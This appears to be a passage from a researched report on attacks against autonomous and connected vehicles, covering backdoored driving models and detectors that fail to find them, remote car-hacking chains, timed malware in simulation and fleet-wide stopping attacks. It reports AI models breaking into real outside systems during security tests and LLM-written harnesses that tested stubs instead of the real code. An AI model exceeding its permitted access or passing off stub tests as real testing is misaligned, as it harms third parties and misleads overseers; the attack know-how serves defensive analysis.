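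In a trigger search, engineers look for a small change to the input that reliably produces a particular output. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for image classifiers, flags a model if an unusually small change is enough to move images into one category. This assumes that the attacker chose a trigger the search can find, such as a fixed patch on an image, rather than an event such as two cars passing together. Even for static images, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that defences for object detectors, the models that locate pedestrians and cars, lag behind those for classifiers.

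Trigger search and weight inspection may both fail against a skilled attacker who can edit weights. Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on models they had altered. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The researchers also proved that no efficient program can reliably distinguish their backdoored weights from clean weights with similar noise, provided that a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as experts believe. A company with a trusted copy of the original model can still compare digests to check whether the weights have been changed, but this would not show whether a change was malicious.

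Engineers can instead watch for a backdoor becoming active. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on the normal internal activity of one of their models. The detector caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. At ten inputs a second, that would mean a false alarm about every four seconds, so a car couldn't brake each time. The detector also relies on the attacker making an abrupt change at one point in the model, and the researchers acknowledge that spreading the change over several layers could hide it.

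Retraining can weaken a backdoor, but it works best when engineers already have a good approximation of the trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructed likely triggers for a type of image-and-text model and then trained the model to ignore them, which reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%. The repair required full access to the model and some clean, labelled images. Retraining without the trigger gave inconsistent results in tests by Choudhary and colleagues. Retraining also works only if the backdoor is in a part of the model that training can change. The trigger detector that Briglia and colleagues added to the architecture has no learned weights, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves it intact.

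Comparing independently trained models applies the idea of an independent rebuild to machine learning. Two honest training runs can produce different weights, so engineers have to compare the models' behaviour instead of their digests. The world-model experiment gives a rough idea of the benefit. With the trigger present, the poisoned system chose an unsafe path in 90.3% of cases and the clean one in 17.5%. If their errors were independent, and the car braked whenever either system called for it, both would fail in about

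0.903 × 0.175 = 0.158, or 16% of cases.

If both systems had learned from the same poisoned clips, they would fail together in at least 82% of cases, assuming that one system's failure doesn't make the other's less likely. The defence therefore depends on the attacker not having reached both sets of training data, which may not hold if two teams buy labels from the same firm. None of the four driving studies tested this defence. Ordinary disagreements between the models would also make the car brake unnecessarily.

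For sensors, Hallyburton and Pajic recommend protecting the firmware first, with secure boot, code signing and regular checks of which code the sensor is running. These checks also have to cover calibration tables and settings, which a signature on the main firmware often leaves out. They can only detect changes made after the carmaker approves the firmware. If the approved version already contains malware, the sensor will pass every check, so someone independent of the supplier has to audit the firmware before approval.

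## Exploiting vulnerabilities in vehicles already in service

An attacker with no inside access and no way to tamper with a car before delivery can still exploit software flaws once the car is in service. The flaw may be in the car itself or on a server that sends it commands. Such a flaw rarely gives direct control of the brakes, so the danger depends on which other systems the attacker can reach through it.

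### From an open port to the brakes

A remote attack on a car's driving functions typically has four stages:

1. The attacker finds an exposed service, a program that accepts messages from outside the car by cellular, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection.
2. A flaw in that service gives the attacker a foothold, the ability to run code on one computer.
3. The attacker crosses internal boundaries, such as a gateway, to reach the network that carries driving commands.
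4. The attacker sends commands that the steering, brake or engine ECU accepts.

The 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee went through all four. Researchers had shown since 2010 that false messages on the CAN bus could affect a car's physical systems, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access to send them. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) answered that objection by demonstrating a remote attack on an unmodified car.

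The exposed service was on the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. According to the company's chronology (FCA US, 2015), Fiat Chrysler had unintentionally left a communications port open, so the unit accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. An attacker needed access to Sprint's mobile network to reach the port. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) recalls that he and Valasek could break into any of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room, as long as the vehicle was switched on.

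A gateway chip stopped the head unit from sending CAN messages directly. The two researchers were able to reprogram the chip because it didn't verify new code. Miller doubts they would have continued if it had, in which case they would have shown only a compromised head unit. When Keen Security Lab, a Chinese team, attacked a Tesla Model S in 2016, the car's gateway had the same weakness. Tesla then added code signing to the gateway.

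By July 2015, the pair could disable the Jeep's transmission. At lower speeds they could also kill the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes, according to a Wired report quoted in CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). They could steer only in reverse. After further research they controlled steering and braking at speed, and once had to have the Jeep towed out of a ditch.

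A robotaxi would make the last stage easier. Its main computer already sends steering and braking commands at every speed, so an attacker who reached that computer wouldn't need to work out which messages the ECUs act on.

### The Jeep recall

Fiat Chrysler knew about the open port long before the public did. The main dates in its chronology are:

- **January 2014:** An outside firm finds the flaw during a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. The radio's supplier starts work on a fix.
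- **July 2014:** The factory starts installing the fix in new vehicles.
- **16 July 2015:** The company releases an update for vehicles already on the road.
- **23 July 2015:** Sprint finishes blocking the port across its network, and the company files a safety recall.

Vehicles on the road therefore waited 18 months for a fix, including 12 months after new vehicles started receiving it. Owners then had to download the update or visit a dealer. Sprint's block required no action from owners and removed the known long-range risk a week after the update came out. The company blocked the short-range wireless flaws on 27 July.

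Fiat Chrysler concluded that the flaw was not legally a safety defect, but agreed to a recall after NHTSA requested one. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) closed the resulting investigation, which covered 1,424,519 vehicles, and judged that the remedies appeared to have worked. The agency examined 30 complaints and field reports of suspected hacking and confirmed none. Owners had submitted 26 of the 30 after Wired published its story.

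That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Miller writes that the attack on the Jeep left almost no forensic traces. He and Valasek attacked the car hundreds of times and reprogrammed its ECUs tens of times, but it never reported a problem to the manufacturer. An investigator who relied on such a car's records could easily have missed a real attack.

The investigation also looked at other carmakers that used radios from the same supplier, Harman. Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley had bought similar units, but NHTSA found that their cars had safety systems that would stop the attack (Claims Journal, 2016). The danger from Harman's units could therefore vary greatly between carmakers.

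### What later attacks on cars reached

The closest recent parallel to the Jeep attack is one on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Researchers at PCAutomotive, a security testing company, got into the car's infotainment system over Bluetooth, moved into its internal network, and then set up a cellular connection so that they could reconnect from anywhere. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that they could track the car, record conversations inside it, operate the doors, windows, wipers and lights, and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving.

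The Nissan Leaf attack did not give the hackers control of the throttle or brakes, according to Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025). It also had to begin within Bluetooth range, so it would be harder to repeat across a whole model line than the Jeep attack. But control of the steering alone is enough to cause a crash, and an attacker needs to be near the car only once.

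Hacking contests show how many footholds are available. At Pwn2Own Automotive in January 2026, researchers demonstrated 76 previously unknown vulnerabilities and won $1,047,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). The targets included infotainment systems, chargers and automotive operating systems (Trend Micro, *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems*). A contestant who breaks into an infotainment unit on a bench has completed the first two stages of an attack, but the results don't show whether a gateway in a complete car would have blocked the third.

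Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, notes in *Research Only?* that researchers have taken over unmodified passenger cars several times in fifteen years, including their brakes, steering and drivetrain, but finds little evidence of similar attacks outside research. Savage treats this as a question of what makes an attack attractive. On that view, attacks may become more common once a single break-in could affect thousands of driverless cars.

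### Through apps, dealer portals and company servers

An attacker can also send commands to a car through the manufacturer's servers, without breaking into the car itself. Owners lock, locate and start their cars with phone apps, and dealers and support staff can do similar things through web portals. The car accepts these commands because they come from the manufacturer's server, so a flaw in how the server checks permissions can be as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the car.

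In 2024, researchers found a flaw in Kia's back-end interface, through which apps and websites send requests to the company's servers. An attacker needed only a car's licence plate number to begin. VicOne, an automotive security company, lists theft and unauthorised access among the possible consequences in *Now-Patched Kia Vulnerabilities Could Have Allowed Remote Control*. *How Subaru's IVI System Admin Panel Vulnerability Could Have Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, also from VicOne, describes a similar problem in an administration panel for Subaru's Starlink service, which lets owners lock, unlock and start their cars remotely.

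These functions fall far short of controlling how the car drives. Someone who unlocks a car can steal it, and someone who tracks its location can stalk the owner. But an intruder cannot steer a car through a server that accepts only requests to lock, locate and start it. The Austin dealership's service limited its intruder in the same way, by refusing horn commands late at night.

That protection disappears if the server can also install software. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit that began at a contractor's public web application. Weak passwords and a badly configured firewall let the researchers take full control of a manufacturer's telematics servers, which exchange data with its cars. Those servers could send new firmware to the telematics unit in each car, and the unit accepted a modified version. The researchers then used the unit to reach the CAN bus,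 and through it the engine and transmission.

Kaspersky concludes that an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine in a moving car, and that every connected vehicle from the same manufacturer was exposed. Kaspersky doesn't name the manufacturer or report trying either effect on the road, so outsiders can't check how far the attack would have gone. Like the Jeep's gateway chip, the telematics unit ran code that a proper signature check would have rejected.

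| Case | Way in | Access to doors, data or starting | Access to driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Cellular connection to the head unit | Radio, wipers, location | Steering, brakes, engine, transmission |
| Kia, 2024 | Back-end interface | Unauthorised access and theft | None reported |
| Volkswagen group, 2024 | Exposed cloud data | Location and owners' contact details | None |
| Subaru, 2025 | Administration panel | Locks, engine start, location | None reported |
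| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Bluetooth, then cellular | Doors, windows, location, conversations | Steering only |
| Unnamed manufacturer, 2025 | Contractor's web application | Telematics data and controls | Engine and transmission, according to Kaspersky |

The Volkswagen case was a data leak that involved no commands. gHale (2026) reports in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* that data from about 800,000 electric cars, including precise locations and owners' home addresses, was open on the internet for months. A whistleblower tipped off a group of ethical hackers, who exposed the leak.

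A robotaxi company's servers have more control over vehicles than an owner's app does, so an intruder with a fleet operator's permissions could affect traffic across a city without breaching any security boundary inside a car.

### The shift from the car to the cloud

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology have measured how common such flaws are. Srijita Basu and four colleagues collected 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024, mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, gives the largest groups:

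| Location of the flaw | Share of the 413 |
|---|---|
| External applications | 36.2% |
| Chips and embedded software | 23.5% |
| Telematics | 14.8% |

The team compared these reports with research covering 2010 to 2019. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, writes that the share involving apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. The shift remained when the team applied the older study's method to the newer reports, so a change of categories doesn't explain it. Many of the flaws were elementary, and Basu mentions passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

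*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) places 321 vulnerabilities, or 49.5% of its total, outside the vehicle. Cloud platforms account for 245 of them, and phone apps for most of the rest. Some apps tied control commands only to the vehicle's identification number, with no further encryption, so an attacker could record a command and send it again.

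Neither study shows that cars have become easier or harder to hack. A component's share of reported flaws can rise because researchers examine it more closely, and testing a phone app costs far less than testing a brake ECU. Basu's team found that chip makers differ in how openly they report flaws, so chips may be under-represented. About 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity, but that rating describes the software flaw and doesn't mean that an attacker could reach the brakes. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

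Basu's main recommendation is to separate the systems that control the vehicle from infotainment and anything else with an outside connection. This separation would have hindered the attacks on the Jeep and the Leaf. It protects much less against an attack through a server that has legitimate authority over driving, which robotaxi fleets usually have.

### Searching Autoware for flaws an attacker could reach

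These counts mostly concern conventional connected cars. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent search for weaknesses in autonomy software. The researchers examined the open-source system Autoware and tested whether large language models could confirm the weaknesses they suspected.

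Their threat model gives the attacker four channels:

- a false stream of sensor data that enters perception or localization;
- an unauthorised program that joins the middleware and sends or reads messages;
- a compromised program inside the system that sends correctly formatted but harmful messages, such as old data or impossible values;
- false map, route or localization data.

The study excluded physical attacks on sensors, tampering in the supply chain and attacks through roadside equipment. All the work took place in simulation or on ordinary computers, without a vehicle.

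The researchers began with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Across 185 packages, they found 1,375 decision rules that affect safety, such as when to stop or yield, and 1,161 of these were in planning. They also found 482 paths from an outside input to a safety-relevant output. Some of these paths may be impossible in practice, because the analysis linked the inputs and outputs of whole packages without tracing the data through every function.

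Of 2,274 validation checks in Autoware, 1,789 test whether a value is within a range or past a threshold, while only 22 test whether data is late or out of date and 6 test whether a number is valid. A range check would accept a correctly formatted list of objects from two seconds ago, before a pedestrian stepped into the road. The low counts suggest where a reviewer should look, though they don't prove that a necessary check is missing.

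To confirm a weakness, someone has to run the suspect code with hostile inputs. The usual tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records crashes. It needs a harness, a small test program that sets up the right conditions and passes each input to the code under test. Writing harnesses by hand is slow, so Haque and colleagues used two language models to write them.

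They scored every site in the code for relevance to safety and selected all 740 that scored at least 5 out of 11. Each of the two models wrote two harnesses per site, one with the static analysis results and one without, for a total of 2,960. If a harness failed to compile, the model received the error messages and had up to three attempts to fix it.

| Stage | Harnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the models | 2,960 | 100% |
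| Compiled at the first attempt | 701 | 24% |
| Compiled after repair | 1,575 | 53% |
| Linked and ran in the fuzzer | 652 | 22% |
| Confirmed a weakness in Autoware | 0 | 0% |

About 80% of the first failures came from missing or misplaced files. The repairs often made things worse. When a model couldn't connect its harness to a piece of Autoware, it tended to write a simple replacement, known as a stub. The harness then compiled but tested the stub instead of the suspect code. Of the 652 harnesses that ran, 37 crashed, all because of faults in stubs.

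### Why finding nothing proves little

A test that finds no flaw is reassuring only if it would probably have found one. Let p be the probability that a site has a real flaw before testing, and d the probability that the test would detect it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 5%. A test that detects 90% of flaws would reduce it to about 0.5%, but if d is close to zero, it stays near 5%. Haque and colleagues say that their effective success rate approached zero under a strict definition that requires a harness to run the real code. The harnesses that did run had 60 seconds each instead of the planned 600. The zero in the table is therefore a result about the method and leaves open whether Autoware contains exploitable flaws.

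It also provides little evidence about stronger AI. Both models, codestral:22b and gpt-oss:20b, were open-weight and ran locally on a machine with a single consumer graphics card. Even between these two, the results differed widely. With the help of static analysis, 64% of gpt-oss's harnesses compiled at the first attempt, compared with only 6% of codestral's. The main obstacle was connecting a test to a large codebase, which is ordinary software engineering, so a more capable coding agent might overcome it.

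Frontier models had already become much better at attacking software. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

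Later events support the part about exploitation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Cars are harder targets in some respects, because their firmware is often secret and an attacker may need a real ECU to test an exploit. These obstacles delay the first successful attack more than later ones, since an attack that works on one car will usually work on others with the same software. Anthropic puts safeguards on its generally available models, but those on a company's servers can't stop someone who runs an equally capable open-weight model.

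### The race between exploit and patch

Epoch AI's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws matters most after a flaw becomes known. Suppose a car receives a patch T days after disclosure, and an attacker needs E days to turn the disclosed flaw into a working attack. The car is exposed for

max(0, T − E) days.

If attackers work faster, E shrinks and the exposure grows, even if the carmaker is no slower than before. A fix can also disclose the flaw. Anyone who compared the radio software in a new Jeep from late 2014 with the previous year's version might have noticed the change, while older vehicles did not get the same fix until July 2015. That 12-month gap would have left six months to use an exploit that took six months to build, and almost the whole year to use one that took a week.

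Carmakers have often been slow to respond to reported flaws. PCAutomotive began reporting the Leaf's flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024, according to SecurityWeek. The public learned of them in April 2025, when Nissan declined to give details of its countermeasures. Slides from the security conference TROOPERS cite a report that General Motors took five years to fix a flaw that allowed a full takeover of cars with its OnStar service. About 2 million cars used the affected version, which had no remote update function, so GM had to devise a way to update them remotely. The slides describe this as the company more or less hacking itself.

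A long service life multiplies the problem. Suppose someone discloses a serious, remotely exploitable flaw in a particular model every three years, each patch takes six months, and attackers can exploit a flaw immediately. Over 15 years, a lifetime that Medam and Bruce think vehicles may exceed, the car would be exposed for

5 × 0.5 = 2.5 years.

If AI tripled the rate of discovery to one flaw a year, and the exposed periods didn't overlap, the car would be exposed for a total of 7.5 years, or half its life. Cutting the patch time to a week would reduce that to 15 weeks. In this example, faster patching matters far more than the number of flaws, and it is the part a carmaker can control.

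Finding flaws faster also helps defenders. A carmaker that uses the same AI tools before a release can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find years later. New software under active development benefits most. Old firmware benefits less because its supplier may have stopped maintaining it or gone out of business, and a regulator or carmaker may require new tests before anyone can install a change to a brake ECU. If support ends in year 10, a flaw found in year 11 will remain unpatched for as long as the car is in use.

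Robotaxi operators are better placed than private owners to respond to a vulnerability. Waymo's flood restrictions reached every affected car on the day of the incident, and an operator can disable an exposed service or keep cars in the depot until a patch is ready. But an operator can update software that quickly only if it controls the software. It depends on the carmaker and its suppliers for fixes to the production car on which the robotaxi is built. Fiat Chrysler's supplier started on a fix immediately but still needed six months to get it into new vehicles.

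## What an attacker can do with control of the software

A single bad command from a compromised main computer usually harms nobody, because the result also depends on the car's speed, the road's grip, nearby traffic and any safeguards the attacker doesn't control.

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another at the same speed, and an attacker makes it accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It will hit the car ahead after √(2 × 30/2) ≈ 5.5 seconds. A sideways acceleration of only 1 metre per second squared becomes dangerous much sooner. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it starts to leave the lane after √(2 × 0.85/1) ≈ 1.3 seconds.

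During that time, an emergency braking system may intervene, a human driver may take over, or other road users may get out of the way. An attacker can avoid these responses by acting when little time is left or by making changes too small for anyone to notice.

### From a sudden swerve to a fleet-wide attack

A sudden dangerous command, such as a swerve into oncoming traffic, can kill people within seconds. The attack works only if there is something for the car to hit, and the car's strange behavior is obvious afterwards.

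A small persistent bias is harder to spot. The altered braking figure in the earlier supply-chain example was such a bias, since the car drove normally until it had to stop on a wet road. A bias can also do damage without causing a crash. *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (2024) cites simulations of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. In these simulations, slight interference with one car reduced traffic flow and increased energy use because the effect spread to other vehicles.

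An attacker can also keep a car from moving. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) treats a permanent, needless stop as an attack in its own right and describes a flaw in planning logic that could leave a car waiting indefinitely for stationary objects to move.

An attacker can combine different effects across several vehicles. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulated an attack on three cars in a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow one another closely. One car received data that placed the vehicle ahead 60 metres closer than it was, and the car behind it had its acceleration fixed at 2 metres per second squared. These two cars collided 25 seconds after the attack began. The third car could no longer detect anything ahead and hit the vehicle in front within 5 seconds.

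### RoboTack and the choice of moment

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that measured how much the timing of an attack matters. The researchers tested malware called RoboTack on Baidu's Apollo driving system in about 2,000 simulated runs. They assumed that the attacker had the source code and could alter the live camera feed, but couldn't tamper with commands to the brakes or steering. An attacker with arbitrary access to the main computer would have more power.

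RoboTack changed pixels in the camera images so that Apollo miscalculated the path of one pedestrian or vehicle. The target could seem to leave the car's lane, enter it or disappear. Apollo's tracking software smooths out small errors between frames, but RoboTack kept its changes within the detector's normal range of error, so the tracker treated them as noise.

The malware chose its moment by estimating the car's safety margin:

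δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A small neural network predicted how far an attack would reduce the margin δ, and RoboTack attacked only when the predicted margin was small enough.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the margin is 17.5 metres, and hiding the pedestrian for one second uses up 15 of them. If the pedestrian is 80 metres away, the car still stops with 42.5 metres to spare under the same attack.

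| Result | RoboTack | Same method at random times | Random targets and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) | 29 of 568 (5.1%) | 0 of 131 |
| Forced emergency braking | 640 of 851 runs (75.2%) | 230 of 851 (27.0%) | 3 of 131 (2.3%) |

The paper's best-known figure, 33 times more forced emergency braking than random attacks, comes from comparing the first and last columns. This exaggerates the effect of timing, because the random attacks also had random targets and took place in a different traffic scenario. Compared with the middle column, which is a fairer baseline, good timing caused about ten times as many accidents and almost three times as much emergency braking.

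Jha and colleagues counted a run as an accident if the margin fell below 4 metres, because the simulator stopped working properly at shorter distances. Some of these runs might have ended as near misses. Apollo attempted emergency braking in every one of them, but too late to keep the 4-metre margin.

Accidents occurred in 235 of 282 runs involving pedestrians, compared with 64 of 286 involving vehicles. Apollo's lidar software recognised vehicles at distances where it still missed pedestrians, so it was slower to correct false camera data about pedestrians. Making a pedestrian disappear took 14 camera frames, or just under a second.

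These percentages come from a 2020 version of Apollo with two cameras, one lidar and no radar, and they are a poor guide to how often an attack on a current robotaxi would succeed. Good timing should still help an attacker, because its advantage comes from stopping distances rather than from a particular flaw in Apollo.

### Attacks on a driver-assistance system

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) simulates an attacker who can change openpilot's acceleration, braking and steering commands. In the simulations, a car running openpilot approaches a slower car at 60 mph. The attack software monitors the openpilot car's speed, lane position and distance to the car ahead. It changes commands when doing so would be most dangerous, while keeping each one within openpilot's own safety limits.

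The researchers combined four traffic scenarios, six types of attack and three starting distances, and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,440 simulations. They counted a hazard when the car got too close to the one ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

| Attack | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 66.7% | 66.7% | 5.0 s |
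| Braking | 96.2% | 0% | 2.8 s |
| Steering left | 37.5% | 0.4% | 1.3 s |
| Steering right | 100% | 100% | 1.4 s |
| Acceleration and steering | 100% | 100% | 1.5 s |
| Braking and steering | 100% | 0% | 2.8 s |
| All attacks | 83.4% | 44.5% | 2.4 s |

Attacks with random start times and durations caused hazards in 39.8% of runs and accidents in 22.9%. Choosing when to attack therefore helped here too, though less than in the RoboTack experiment. Openpilot raised no alert in 1,197 of the 1,201 hazardous runs, and its forward collision warning never sounded.

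The overall accident rate depends heavily on the simulated road. The car started near a guardrail on its right, on a road that curved left, so a small push to the right always ended in a crash and a push to the left almost never did.

### How much a human driver can help

The human driver in these tests was also simulated, and took 2.5 seconds to act after an alert or an unusual movement. Zhou and colleagues first tried slightly stronger commands, which this driver could notice. The driver halved the crashes from unwanted acceleration, but the sudden braking created new hazards in two thirds of those runs, for example by leaving the car stopped in its lane. The driver prevented no hazards from attacks on steering alone, because the car was in danger within 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average.

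When the attacker kept commands within openpilot's limits, the simulated driver prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs. This result is probably too pessimistic, because the study's list of warning signs includes hard braking, unusual acceleration or steering, and excess speed, but not a shrinking gap to the car ahead. A real driver watching the road would have about five seconds to notice that gap closing.

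Real people do badly at other tasks, however. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 people in a driving simulator whose partial automation malfunctioned. When the system reached its limits in a bend, all of them entered the oncoming lane, although they took only 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering. When the car braked for no reason, 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator.

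The openpilot experiment also left out automatic emergency braking and the checks in the device that connects openpilot to the car. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) added both to the same kind of simulation. With similar safeguards, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that safety mechanisms prevented 19% to 100% of accidents, depending on the attack and on which safeguards were active. Driver intervention prevented 40% to 69%. Those attacks deceived perception and didn't alter commands directly, so the figures don't show how the same safeguards would have performed in the 2022 tests. But they suggest that a high success rate against an unprotected system can fall sharply with independent safeguards.

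In a robotaxi, the whole burden falls on automatic safeguards.

### The traces that attacks leave

If attacks change how a car's computer behaves, engineers might detect them before a crash. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) looked for such changes on real hardware at Cal Poly Pomona. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the vehicle's software and network.

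The test vehicles were small research robots that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, using a single camera. Each trial had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack, and the researchers ran ten trials for each attack. They tested five classes:

- FGSM, which makes one calculated change to the pixels of each image;
- PGD, which refines such changes over several rounds;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which alter data passing between parts of the system;
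- denial of service, which delays or discards data;
- phantom attacks, which project false lane markings onto the ground.

The table shows results for one of the two robot types. Steering change is the average deviation on the robot's own steering scale, and it was 0.02 during normal driving.

| Attack | Steering change | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
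| PGD | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Man-in-the-middle, false camera images | 0.34 | +9% | −1% |
| Man-in-the-middle, altered steering output | 0.72 | +2% | No real change |
| Denial of service, discarded frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |
| Phantom lane markings | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |

The patterns differ enough to help distinguish the attacks. A large steering change with normal computing performance suggests that someone is altering commands or showing the camera false scenery. A sharp drop in frame rate with steady steering suggests denial of service. But ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The steering change from altered output varied so much that its standard deviation, 0.71, was almost as large as the average.

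A careful attacker could also avoid some of these traces. PGD slowed the robot because the robot's own computer had to calculate the changes, whereas RoboTack used only 4% more of the graphics processor. If the main computer reports its own processing time, an attacker who controls it can falsify that figure too.

### From small robots to full-size cars

The physical effects of an attack grow with the vehicle's speed. If an attack cuts a camera's frame rate by 75% from 30 frames a second, images arrive 0.13 seconds apart. In that time a robot at 1.5 metres per second moves 20 centimetres, but a car at 15 metres per second moves 2 metres. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same deceleration the car needs 100 times as far to stop. Denial of service barely affected the robots' steering, but it could be much more dangerous in a robotaxi.

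Attacks on the camera may carry over less well to a robotaxi because, unlike the robots, it compares several sensors and tracks objects over time. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that fooled an object detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect a complete driving system. They acknowledge that their results may not transfer to larger vehicles. They also did not measure crashes or lane departures, or test any defences, so their results are better evidence about which signals to monitor than about how much harm an attack would do.

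### When stopped cars block a city

An attacker can endanger people without making cars crash. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models what would happen if someone disabled many cars in Manhattan at once. In the model, the disabled cars are spread randomly along each street, stop instantly and stay there. Other drivers can weave between them unless stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are within 14 metres of each other, measured between their centres.

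A street closes when stopped cars happen to form a barrier across every lane. Physicists call this percolation. Unlike an ordinary traffic jam, the barrier exists from the moment the cars stop. For a street of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, the probability of a barrier is

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ), where s is 14 metres.

On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 possible pairs, and each has a 2.8% chance of blocking the road. The probability that at least one does so is

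1 − 0.972³⁶ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

With a third lane and the same density, the probability falls to about 15%, because three cars have to line up. The formula closely matched the team's traffic simulations and a test using recorded positions of real vehicles.

The researchers then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, or about 30% of the vehicles on the road in moderate traffic, the street network broke into separate pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95% of streets stayed open, although in one simulated case 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood south of Central Park.

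Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to divide a city this way. Waymo, for example, averages only about 320 cars per city. But the model assumes that cars stop at random. An attacker who controlled the fleet could choose where they stop, and so block important roads with far fewer cars. The model also leaves out tow trucks and police, who would gradually clear the streets, so it is most useful for estimating the first minutes after an attack.

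### Why an attacker may want a safe stop

Many driverless cars respond to a serious problem with a minimal-risk stop, halting in the safest way still available. Vivek and colleagues list this as a possible outcome of a hack, since security software might detect the compromise and stop the car. An attacker who triggers this response in enough cars can block traffic.

An outage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 showed what such an event might look like. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, and some passengers were reportedly trapped for nearly two hours (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). China then suspended new robotaxi licences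 (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026).

Nobody has reported an attack in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the outage to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk stop in each car. Baidu had not disclosed the cause when service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, an attacker could have produced the same result by cutting the connection, without controlling any car's software.

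Weather can have a similar effect. Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Stopping is still the right response for a single car that can't drive safely. For a fleet, engineers also have to limit how many cars one event can stop, and where they stop. A draft Chinese standard described by 凤凰网 would require a car that loses its connection to choose a reasonable course of action using its own systems. That would help against an attack on the network, but not against an attacker who already controls those systems.

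Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If a city had 20 networks, each serving 5% of its connected cars, a break-in at one would have less than a 10% chance of fragmenting Manhattan. The division works only if the networks don't share a weakness. An attacker who could get one malicious update signed for every car would reach all 20 networks.

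## Confining a compromised component

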